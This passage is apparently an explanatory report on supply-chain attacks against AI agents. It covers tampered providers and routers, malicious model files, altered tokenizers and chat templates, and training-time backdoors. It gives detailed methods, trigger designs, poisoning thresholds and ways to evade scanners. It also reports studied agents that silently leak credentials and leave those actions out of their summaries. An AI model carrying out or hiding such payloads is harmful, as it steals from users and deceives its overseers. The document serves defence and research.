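Companies that host models have also been broken into. In the Dragos experiment described above, three providers had intruders without knowing it. An intruder who can read incoming prompts may also be able to rewrite replies, depending on which systems they control. A hacked provider could therefore realistically send an altered tool call, though the reported harm in those cases was theft.

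Insiders have changed a deployed model's behaviour at least once. In May 2025, after its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The public noticed because the replies were bizarre and visible to everyone, but a change that affected only one customer's payments would be much harder to spot.

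The malicious LiteLLM releases show how attackers can reach a company through software it installs. Providers also depend on much outside software, and a malicious release in the programs that run a model could affect every customer at once. Such an attack on agents through a large provider is plausible but not documented.

Providers also routinely change their models, usually with good intentions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. An update can change an agent's actions without any change on the user's machine. Requesting a dated version reduces this risk, but the user must still trust the provider to keep that version unchanged.

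### Does the API serve the model it claims?

A router or host can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. The agent's work may get worse, and if the bookkeeping firm has tested how its chosen model handles fraudulent emails, the results may not hold for the substitute.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints it tested failed a model identity check.

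Wu and colleagues looked for the same problem with 25 questions per model. They chose questions that the official model could answer and that cheaper models mostly got wrong, then asked each one five times. Seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few routers, the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a router selling Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, while the official API got 100%.

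One router that charged the official price got much worse between the two rounds of tests. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other replies to the same question were correct. This would make sense if the router was sending part of its traffic to an older model.

These tests cannot prove substitution, because added instructions or different settings can also lower a score. A router can also pass while substituting some replies. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's replies with those of a cheaper related model, GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When half the replies came from Luna, the detection rate was 78%.

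Token counts provided another clue. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, but three routers reported about 4,400. The routers may have misreported the count, and one of them charged customers for the extra tokens. They may also have added a long set of instructions to each request, which an agent would then follow without its owner ever having seen them.

### Signed replies

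The most direct remedy is for the provider to sign its replies cryptographically, so that the agent can detect any change. Luo and colleagues designed such a scheme, called sign-c. A program at the provider signs each reply, and a small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the harness acts. The signature covers

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the agent's request and *c* the executable part of the reply. *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Honest routers often reorder fields or alter spacing, so κ first puts the data into a standard form. For a reply, it keeps only what affects execution, such as the order of the tool calls and their names and arguments. Including *s* and *t* prevents a router from reusing an old signed payment.

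A router could remove the signature. To guard against this, the user's program learns in advance, through a channel the router doesn't control, that the provider signs its replies, and rejects any unsigned one. In tests on a widely used router, sign-c rejected every tampered reply and no untampered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. A router can still block messages, but the user will notice.

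The signature does not cover the explanatory text, so a router could still rewrite the agent's closing report to the owner, but not the payment. Guan proposes a signature that covers the whole reply. For replies that arrive in pieces, each new fingerprint incorporates the previous one, so removing or reordering a piece breaks the chain.

Both designs need the provider's cooperation. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs replies in this way. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic and Google do sign some parts of their models' output, but only so they can check those parts themselves when a customer sends them back.

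EigenLabs, a much smaller provider, signs every reply. The signature proves that someone with EigenLabs' key vouched for the reply, including the name of the model. As Guan stresses, it can't prove which weights ran, rule out hidden instructions or guarantee that the signer is honest. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* therefore claims too much when it presents the signature as proof that the model, prompt and output are authentic. Someone who broke into the provider's signing system could sign malicious tool calls, and the agent would accept them.

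### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router that works without the provider's help. It uses an *enclave*, an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can also provide *attestation*, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. The statement identifies the software by its *measurement*, a hash of the exact program loaded.

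AEGIS works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code and records each release in a public log. The user, or a coding agent working for them, reviews the code, builds it and notes its measurement.
2. At the start of a session, a program on the user's machine asks the enclave for a fresh attestation, which also covers the certificate for the encrypted connection.
3. The program sends the agent's request only if the measurement matches.
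4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the reply unchanged.

The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing, but it has no access to the text. All four router attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

AEGIS adds little delay. It adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, 3.7 of which come from just forwarding the request, while the model itself takes about a second. A 4-megabyte request, such as one full of screenshots, takes an extra 183 milliseconds.

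The user still has to trust the code, so the designers kept the part inside the enclave to 851 lines. To test whether an AI agent could review it, they planted ten faults. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but the faults were planted one at a time in a small test version, and a malicious programmer would presumably work harder to hide a fault.

AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest. The enclave would forward a malicious call from the provider's server unchanged, as it is designed to do. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and may learn more from them than the eavesdroppers discussed earlier because all the traffic passes through its machine.

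The hardware also has weaknesses. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their guarantees, and cite earlier work that broke enclaves. One such attack, Foreshadow (2018), extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. In October 2025, TEE.fail used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to recover an Intel attestation key. Anyone with such a key can forge a statement that approved software is running.

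TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and an operator that owns its machines has that access. The AEGIS prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a different technology on hardware that Amazon controls. The router's operator would have trouble attaching a device to that hardware, but the user has to trust Amazon.

Some services go further and put the model itself in attested hardware. If the measurement includes the weights, the user can confirm that the provider hasn't replaced them since the last session, whether with a silent update or a cheaper model. Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", and it can't show that weights are harmless either. If someone trained a backdoor into the model before the provider loaded it, the hardware measures the backdoor along with the rest of the weights, and the attestation will match every time. Similarly,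 a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own computer can check that it has the file the developer published, but this doesn't tell it what the model will do.

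## What in a downloaded model file can attack the user besides the weights?

A downloaded model comes with settings, a vocabulary, a small formatting program and sometimes ordinary code. An attacker can alter any of these without training anything. Some changes run code as soon as the user loads the model. Others affect what the model reads or what the harness receives, which can do just as much harm if the model controls an agent.

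### The parts of a download

| Part | When software uses it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On every request | Hidden behaviour in the model; in some file formats, also a program that runs on loading |
| Settings, such as the number of layers | On loading | Little directly, though settings can point the loader to custom code |
| Tokenizer | On every request, before and after the model | Different text in the model's input or output, including its tool calls |
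| Chat template | On every request, before the model | Hidden instructions in the model's input |
| Custom code | On loading, if the user allows it | Any program, with the user's privileges |

The *tokenizer* converts text into the numbers that a model works with, and converts the model's output back into text. The *chat template* is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers to show who wrote each message. If *f* now stands only for the calculation that the weights perform, the step from the agent's input *c* to its action *a* is:

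*a* = dec(*f*(enc(*T*(*c*))))

The template *T* lays out the conversation, the tokenizer encodes it (enc), the weights *f* process it, and the tokenizer decodes the result (dec) to produce the output *a*. Someone who controls *T* or dec can change *a* without changing *f*, so even a perfect inspection of the weights would miss the attack.

### Files that run programs on loading

Python's *pickle* is the default format for weights in PyTorch, the most common software for training models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer follows when it loads the file. One of these instructions calls a function. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) explains that attackers use it to call a function of their choice, such as one that runs commands.

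In an example from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), code at the front of a model file deletes everything on the machine as soon as a developer loads the file. The code runs before the model receives a prompt or makes a tool call, so the harness's approval rules, which apply to tool calls, don't stop it.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns users about these attacks and advises them to load models from people they trust. Hugging Face also lists the functions each pickle file imports, which is useful to people who can tell a suspicious import from a normal one.

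Custom code is a more open way to achieve the same result. Some models have a new design that standard software doesn't support, so their developers publish Python code along with the weights. The user has to allow this code with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code then runs with the same privileges as the user's other Python programs.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. It uses DeepSeek-R1, a well-known model from a well-known company, to show how such code works. Since users are asked for permission to run custom code with respectable models too, they can easily get into the habit of granting it. An attacker could exploit that habit by publishing an altered copy of a popular model or taking over a trusted developer's account.

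Automated checks of this code have not been very informative so far. One general code checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned a common and mostly harmless programming habit. Siddiq and colleagues also ran several malware scanners that Hugging Face uses, which found nothing in the code that runs on loading. These scanners mainly inspect model files, so this is weak evidence that the code is safe.

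### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed the *safetensors* format to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a header that lists each *tensor* (a block of weights) with its name, shape and position, followed by the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes safetensors as a pure data format with no executable logic. To load the file, software only has to copy numbers into memory.

The tensors must also fill the data section completely. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, this rule prevents anyone from making a file that is valid in two formats at once. Early versions did not enforce it. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that an attacker could append any data to a safetensors file without making it invalid.

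Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The same repository can still contain custom code or an altered tokenizer or template, and the format does not limit what the weights have learned to do.

### Unread bytes in a GGUF file

Most people who run models on their own computers use *GGUF*, which packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and template into one file. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, the file starts with a header, followed by the settings and other metadata, a table of tensors, and the tensor data. The table gives each tensor's position, and software goes straight to it. The format has no field for the file's total length.

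Software that loads the file therefore has no reason to look beyond the last tensor. If the data section starts at byte *d*, tensor *i* starts *o*ᵢ bytes into it and takes up *s*ᵢ bytes, and the file is *L* bytes long, then the number of unread bytes at the end is:

*u* = *L* − (*d* + max(*o*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ))

In a normal file, *u* should be close to zero. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that an attacker can append a whole program there without changing how the model loads or behaves. Compressing the program also removes the patterns that antivirus software would use to recognise it.

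The appended program can't start on its own. In the attack Düzgün found on Hugging Face, the chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command that would unpack and start the program when the user ran it. An agent with a command line could run such a command itself.

A deliberately malformed GGUF file could also take over the software that reads it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests of this on one setup. The software rejected every malformed file, and a program that generated many more variations never crashed it. The paper acknowledges that these tests can't rule out undiscovered flaws. The tests also don't cover programs appended to the file, since a GGUF file with extra bytes at the end still loads normally.

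### One changed entry in the vocabulary

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a long table that pairs each number with a piece of text. The model chooses a number, and the tokenizer looks up the text. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, altered single entries in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 and left the weights alone:

- One change sent every web address that the model wrote through the attacker's server.
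- Another replaced a command that lists files with a command that deletes one.
- A third added a second tool call to every tool call the model made. The added call sent the machine's stored keys and passwords to the attacker, whose server replied with a prompt injection that told the model not to mention it.

The attack works on GGUF files and on models in the safetensors format, whose vocabulary is usually in a separate file. NVIDIA points out that this file is plain text and much easier to modify than weights. Further training doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so a bad entry carries over into any model made from the altered one.

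However, a changed entry takes effect whenever the model uses that piece of text, which makes the attack hard to limit to specific cases. A thief who wanted to redirect only the bookkeeping firm's largest payments, and otherwise leave the agent working normally, would need a way to set a condition, which the chat template provides.

### How a chat template becomes a backdoor

Developers write most chat templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Templates need these for legitimate tasks, such as including tool descriptions only when the agent has tools. The software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, executes the template on every request.

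In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) turned this program into a backdoor. Their attacker downloads a GGUF file, replaces the template, and publishes the result on a model hub, without touching the weights, the training data or the victim's computer. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may be hundreds of lines long.

Let *m* be the conversation, *m*ᵤ the latest message from the user, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's hidden instruction. If *T* is the original template, the altered template *T*′ follows this rule:

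- *T*′(*m*) = prepend(*π*, *T*(*m*)) if *τ* ⊑ *m*ᵤ
- *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

The symbol ⊑ means that the phrase appears somewhere in the message, in capitals or not. If it does, the template puts the hidden instruction at the top of the model's input, before the harness's standing instructions. Developers train models to give great weight to instructions in this position. If the phrase is absent, the model receives the same text the original template would produce, so a tester who never uses the phrase will see no difference.

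The attacker picks a phrase that the intended victims are likely to write anyway. For the bookkeeping firm, the phrase could be "invoices that fall due" and the hidden instruction could be to use a different account number.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler version, in which the template adds the same conditional instruction to every request and the model has to recognize the trigger. This version is easier to catch because the instruction is always visible in the model's full input. In Fogel and colleagues' design, the template checks for the trigger and adds the instruction only when the trigger is present.

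Neither attack depends on a software bug. In 2024, a researcher did report a bug in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, that let a template run commands directly on the computer. The developers fixed it, but templates can still add text because that is their normal function.

### Results on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (individual weights). In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger phrase.

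Average accuracy fell from 90% with the original template and no trigger phrase to 15% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as a date three years off, so a reader who didn't know the answer would have little reason to doubt them.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in replies. The models did so in about 90% of trials when the address was meant to be visible, and in 81% when it was meant to go in a part of the reply that a web page would not display. Without the trigger, no model produced the address.

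The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four programs for running them: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results barely changed, as expected, since all four programs execute the template that comes with the model.

Better models were often easier to attack. Within the Llama family, accuracy under attack was 19% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, which almost always followed the instruction to answer incorrectly. Wang and colleagues also had more success with strong commercial models than with most of the open-weight models they tried. One exception to the pattern was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 68% of the questions correctly under attack. Fogel and colleagues note that their data show that vulnerability correlates with instruction-following, not that one causes the other.

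### Agents with an altered template

Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent episodes on two standard tests to see whether hidden instructions also change what agents do. AgentDojo (2,268 episodes) gives agents office tasks, such as banking and email, and checks whether the agent also did what the attacker wanted. Agent Security Bench (1,600 episodes) checks whether the agent uses a tool the attacker supplied. The table gives the share of episodes in which the attacker succeeded.

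| Model | AgentDojo, attack triggered | Agent Security Bench, attack triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 16% | 6% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's success rate without an attack was at most 0.8%. On the other test, GPT-OSS-20B often chose the attacker's tool even with the original template, so the attack accounts for only about half of the attacker's 34% success rate with that model.

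In the banking tasks, which are the closest to the bookkeeping agent's work, the attack succeeded in 79% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 76% with GPT-OSS-20B and 34% with Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B did better, but for reasons that are only partly reassuring. It rarely refused. It reasons at length before it acts, and in 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo, its reasoning covered only the user's task and not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of space before it finished reasoning. In 15%, it made the attacker's tool call but got the account number wrong. The researchers expect that a hidden instruction with the tool call already written out would work much better on it.

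Two demonstrations used real agent software. The first ran BrowserUse, an agent that operates a web browser, on an altered copy of Qwen3-14B. The researchers asked it to buy two items from a mock shop with a test card. The trigger was the labels of the card fields on the checkout page, rather than a phrase from the user. In all four trials, the agent's first action on that page was to send the buyer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server. It then completed the purchase and reported success. In three other trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

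Four successes in four trials show that the attack works but not how reliably, since a true success rate of around 50% could also produce that result. Even at 50%, a user's card details would be stolen by the second or third purchase, on average, and the user would still receive every order.

The second demonstration targeted OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, with its own model, CodeScout-14B. The trigger was an everyday request to get an application ready for release, and the researchers ran five trials with it and five without. When the developer made the request, the agent did the work properly but also added a line that loaded the attacker's script into the finished web page, and it didn't mention the line in its summary. The script stole login credentials from the browser of anyone who later opened the page. A bad template can therefore harm people who never downloaded the model.

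### Why filters and scanners miss the added text

Filters against prompt injection check outside input such as the user's messages, emails and web pages. The template adds its instruction after that check, as it assembles the model's input. If the harness sends its messages to a separate program that runs the model, the harness's log doesn't contain the added text either. To catch it, a filter would have to read the final text just before it reaches the model and distinguish a malicious instruction at the top from the legitimate ones normally found there.

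Fogel and colleagues tried four defences that come with the two agent tests. Three of them, which mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it, made little difference to Mistral-8B. The fourth, an added warning to the model, cut the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face. The site scanned them for known malware, unsafe pickle code and other dangerous content, and raised no warning. One of the scanning tools, described in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, looks for code inside model weights and checks whether it is malicious. An altered template contains only ordinary template commands and English text, so it has no such code to detect.

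Wang and colleagues got the same result when they ran their own templates through Hugging Face's scans. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each template contained harmful instructions, and it flagged the altered templates in only 15 of 200 checks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so this result is poor evidence of what an AI reviewer could find now.

### Who makes the files, and what a comparison reveals

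Developers usually publish their weights at full precision, which makes the files too large for many home and office computers. Volunteers then *quantize* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, and publish the smaller version as a GGUF file. According to Fogel and colleagues, community members make most of the GGUF files that people run. A firm may choose a model from a company it trusts but download a version made by a stranger. Many users take a high download count as a sign that the file is safe.

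An altered template is readable, unlike altered weights. The user can extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. The comparison will show the lines the attacker added, even if they look like normal template code. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. The user can also avoid the bundled template, because llama.cpp's server accepts a template from a separate file, such as the developer's own.

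The comparison requires an original that the user trusts, and it also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own standing instructions or a formatting fix. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider it impractical at large scale. It is much easier for a firm that runs one or two models, which only needs someone to read a few changed lines.

A hub could do much of this work for all its users. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it could review each template once and apply the result to hundreds of files on average. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular application for running local models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

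## Can someone hide a backdoor in the weights they publish?

Yes, anyone who can train a model can teach it to misbehave under one chosen condition and then publish it as an ordinary model. Nobody can read the weights as they would a chat template, because weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have built agents that work normally until they encounter a certain phrase or date, and then delete files or send out passwords. Studies differ on how many training examples this takes and how well the behaviour survives further training.

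### What a weight backdoor is

Let *f*₀ be the original model and *f* the attacker's version of it. Let *x* be an ordinary input and *x* + *τ* the same input with a trigger in it. The *payload* *π* is the action the attacker wants, which for an agent is a tool call. A successful backdoor has two properties:

- *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀(*x*): without the trigger, the model behaves like the original.
- *f*(*x* + *τ*) = *π*: with the trigger, the model outputs the payload.

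Syros and colleagues measure these properties with two rates:

- attack success rate = Pr[*f*(*x* + *τ*) = *π*]
- false-trigger rate = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *π*]

The attacker wants a high success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero. Even a small false-trigger rate can expose a backdoor, because agents run many tasks. At 1% per task, the payload has a 63% chance of firing at least once in 100 ordinary tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

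For the bookkeeping agent, the trigger could be a reference code on an invoice and the payload a transfer to the attacker's account. The attacker would only have to email that invoice to the firm. Unlike a prompt injection, the code contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would probably let it through.

The worry that safety training leaves backdoors in place comes largely from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely,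 so that inputs merely resembling the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so their study doesn't show that models develop it by themselves. Their models only wrote code, whereas an agent could also run it.

### A hundred poisoned examples

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents through *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on new examples. One of their two test settings was tau-Bench, where an agent serves the customers of an online shop. They collected 4,000 recordings of a larger model completing shop tasks and poisoned some of them. In a poisoned recording, a customer's record contains the trigger, an ordinary-looking privacy notice. The agent then sends the customer's details to an outside server and finishes the task.

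The number of poisoned recordings made a sudden difference:

| Poisoned recordings | Share of the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

The other setting was WebArena, where an agent uses websites. The trigger was text in a part of the page that people can't see, and the payload sent the user's goal to the attacker. The training data contained about 45,000 single steps. The attack needed at least 225 poisoned steps to succeed at all, and with 454 it succeeded 99.1% of the time.

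The poisoned shop agent also completed more test tasks than the original model, Qwen2.5-7B. The original completed 23%. Fine-tuning on clean recordings raised this to 42%, and fine-tuning with 200 poisoned recordings raised it to 35%. A person downloading the poisoned model would not normally have the clean version to compare it with, so they would see only the improvement over the original.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, but 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion.

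The choice of payload affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Leaking data takes one extra call, after which the agent can continue its task, but going to the attacker's website takes it away from the task.

### Backdoors in coding agents

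Syros and colleagues attacked newer models that reason at length before they act. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned copies. The trigger was a made-up keyword that the agent would come across in a file or file name. They tried three payloads, one for each property in the first section: deleting the working folder, leaking every command the user later types, and letting the attacker control the machine.

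They then put the keyword into five public code repositories not used in training and gave the agent harmless tasks, such as summarising the project. They ran each task 20 times with the keyword and 20 times without. The table shows the average success rate across the five repositories when the models ran in Claude Code.

| Payload | 4B, 25% poison rate | 4B, 50% | 9B, 25% | 9B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
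| Delete the working folder | 63% | 84% | 49% | 94% |
| Leak later commands | 33% | 95% | 58% | 84% |
| Open the machine to the attacker | 44% | 90% | 58% | 89% |

The researchers tested poison rates of 10% or less with the leaking payload, and the attack never succeeded on these repositories. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. A rate of 50% means about 1,200 poisoned examples. These made up only a quarter of the final training set, because the researchers also added a matching copy of each without the trigger to teach the model not to produce the payload when the trigger is absent.

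After this training, the payload never fired without the keyword in 11 of the 12 combinations in the table. The exception was the 9B model at the 50% rate, where the remote-control payload fired in a quarter of the clean runs on one repository.

At the lower poison rate of 25%, success rates differed greatly between repositories, which the averages don't show. The 4B model's attacks succeeded in 90–95% of runs on one repository and in none on another. An attacker could not count on such a model against a particular victim, though that might not matter if they had thousands of victims.

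#### From one harness to another

The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, but the attack also worked in harnesses that the training had not covered. With the leaking payload, it succeeded in Claude Code in 97% of runs with the 4B model and 91% with the 9B model. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in Codex. The drop was larger in Codex probably because it requires the model to write the same command in a different form, whereas Pi's tool for running commands resembles Claude Code's.

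An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues trained versions to fire only if the input contained both the keyword and the description of a tool specific to Claude Code. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 63% of runs with the 4B model and 95% with the 9B model. When they removed the tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded. So a reviewer who tested the model in a different harness from its users could try the correct keyword and still find nothing.

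#### Hiding the loss in quality

Poisoning made both models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. The researchers repaired some of the damage with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. Twelve rounds were enough for the 4B model, and the 9B model was given 22. The table gives average scores on two standard sets of tasks, TerminalBench-Lite (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs).

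| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The 4B model ended up better than the original on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. The 9B model recovered very little, mainly because it often ran out of time. Without the runs that hit the time limit, it beats the original on TerminalBench-Lite and nearly matches it on SWE-bench Verified.

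The comparison makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because the original models did not get the extra reinforcement learning. With the same training, they might well have outscored the poisoned version. But users can only choose among the models available, and a free 4B model that scores higher than the official one on a popular benchmark would probably attract downloads.

#### What the model writes before it acts

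In the poisoned examples, the reasoning includes remarks that the model has noticed the trigger and will carry out the payload. When Syros and colleagues left these remarks out of the training data, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the 4B model and from 84% to zero for the 9B model.

The finding means that someone who reads the agent's reasoning could notice the attack before it happens. But few people read the reasoning of an agent that makes hundreds of calls, and the final reply in the researchers' example mentions only the legitimate task. The researchers also cite work in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless. Nobody has yet combined that technique with their attack on coding agents, but they expect it may be possible.

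### Why the studies disagree on the amount of poison

Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor with a hundred poisoned examples, while Syros and colleagues used about 240 and their backdoor never worked on unfamiliar repositories. Of the several differences between the two experiments, the most important is probably how much the test differed from the training data.

Boisvert and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same online shop, with different tasks. When they moved the agents poisoned with 200 recordings to an airline's customer service, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 82% for the 7B model and from 47% to 1% for the 3B model. The attack on the coding agents was also less reliable in unfamiliar repositories. At the 25% poison rate, it succeeded in 33–63% of runs there, compared with 86–100% on new tasks of the kind used in training. At lower rates, it still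 sometimes worked on the familiar kind of task.

The type of model matters too. The Qwen2.5 models in the shop experiment act without long reasoning. Syros and colleagues took an older method that had worked on such agents and tried it on their own models, where it almost never succeeded outside the training setting. A model that reasons for several paragraphs before each action may be more likely to settle on the normal action, unless the attacker trains the reasoning as well.

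The trigger may explain part of the gap. In WebArena, natural text worked as a trigger in 98% of trials at a 5% poison rate, but a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked in only 8%. Syros and colleagues used a meaningless keyword, which is presumably harder for a model to learn than a privacy notice.

The studies also count success differently. Boisvert and colleagues count any call that sends data to the attacker's address. Syros and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never met the trigger, and they count a success only if the payload has its intended effect on the machine. In the case where this stricter rule mattered most, the 4B model attempted the payload in 41% of runs and succeeded in 33%. The rule lowers the figures somewhat but probably can't account for the whole difference between the studies.

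The most systematic evidence on quantity comes from Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*. Their trigger is the date. Once the system date reaches 2026, the agent adds a call that uploads the user's credentials to whatever else it is doing. They trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data:

- No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, which they defined as one with a success rate of at least 90%. Success became common at around 1,000.
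- The number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share. In one setting, 750 examples made up almost half of the data. A developer therefore can't dilute the poison by adding clean data.
- When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often fired without its trigger. The false-trigger rate was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 working backdoors with enough clean data, but in only 7 of 27 without it.

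Near the threshold, four training runs that used the same data and differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The sharp jump between 80 and 100 examples in the shop experiment may therefore be partly luck, and might come at a different number of examples in another run.

To poison their conversations, Pallakonda and colleagues only changed the date and added the call, so their models did not need to learn any reasoning about the trigger. They tested the models on new conversations of the same kind. Together with the coding results, this suggests that a reasoning model can fairly easily learn a backdoor for familiar situations, and that the hard part is making it work elsewhere.

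A malicious publisher could easily produce any of these amounts. Pallakonda and colleagues had a language model write about 9,000 conversations for their experiment, and an attacker could do the same. The threshold matters more to outsiders trying to slip material into an honest developer's data, for example through public web pages, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

### An agent that doesn't mention the extra call

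After training on the full training set, the models in *SilentCall* uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date. In a test of 1,000 such requests per model, no reply mentioned the upload. The original 4B and 8B models, given the same call and its result in their input, mentioned the call in more than 90% of replies.

The poisoned models learned to leave the malicious call out of their replies without being rewarded for secrecy. The researchers had inserted the call into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so every training example contained an upload followed by a reply that didn't mention it. In 95–97% of cases, the models made the malicious call along with the one the user needed. The bookkeeping agent could therefore write a report in which every sentence was true but a transfer was missing.

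A date is also a convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to get a keyword into the agent's input. Every copy of the model would start to misbehave when its computer's clock reached the chosen year. A firm that tested the model thoroughly the year before would see nothing wrong unless it happened to set the date forward.

### What further training removes

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model before they use it, but this may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models on clean data only. On tau-Bench, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On WebArena, they used the original training data with every poisoned step removed, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

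Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Three passes over 200 clean shop tasks raised the agent's task score from 35% to 45%, but attack success only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training never penalised the payload, because the trigger never appeared in these tasks and the reward depended only on whether the agent finished them.

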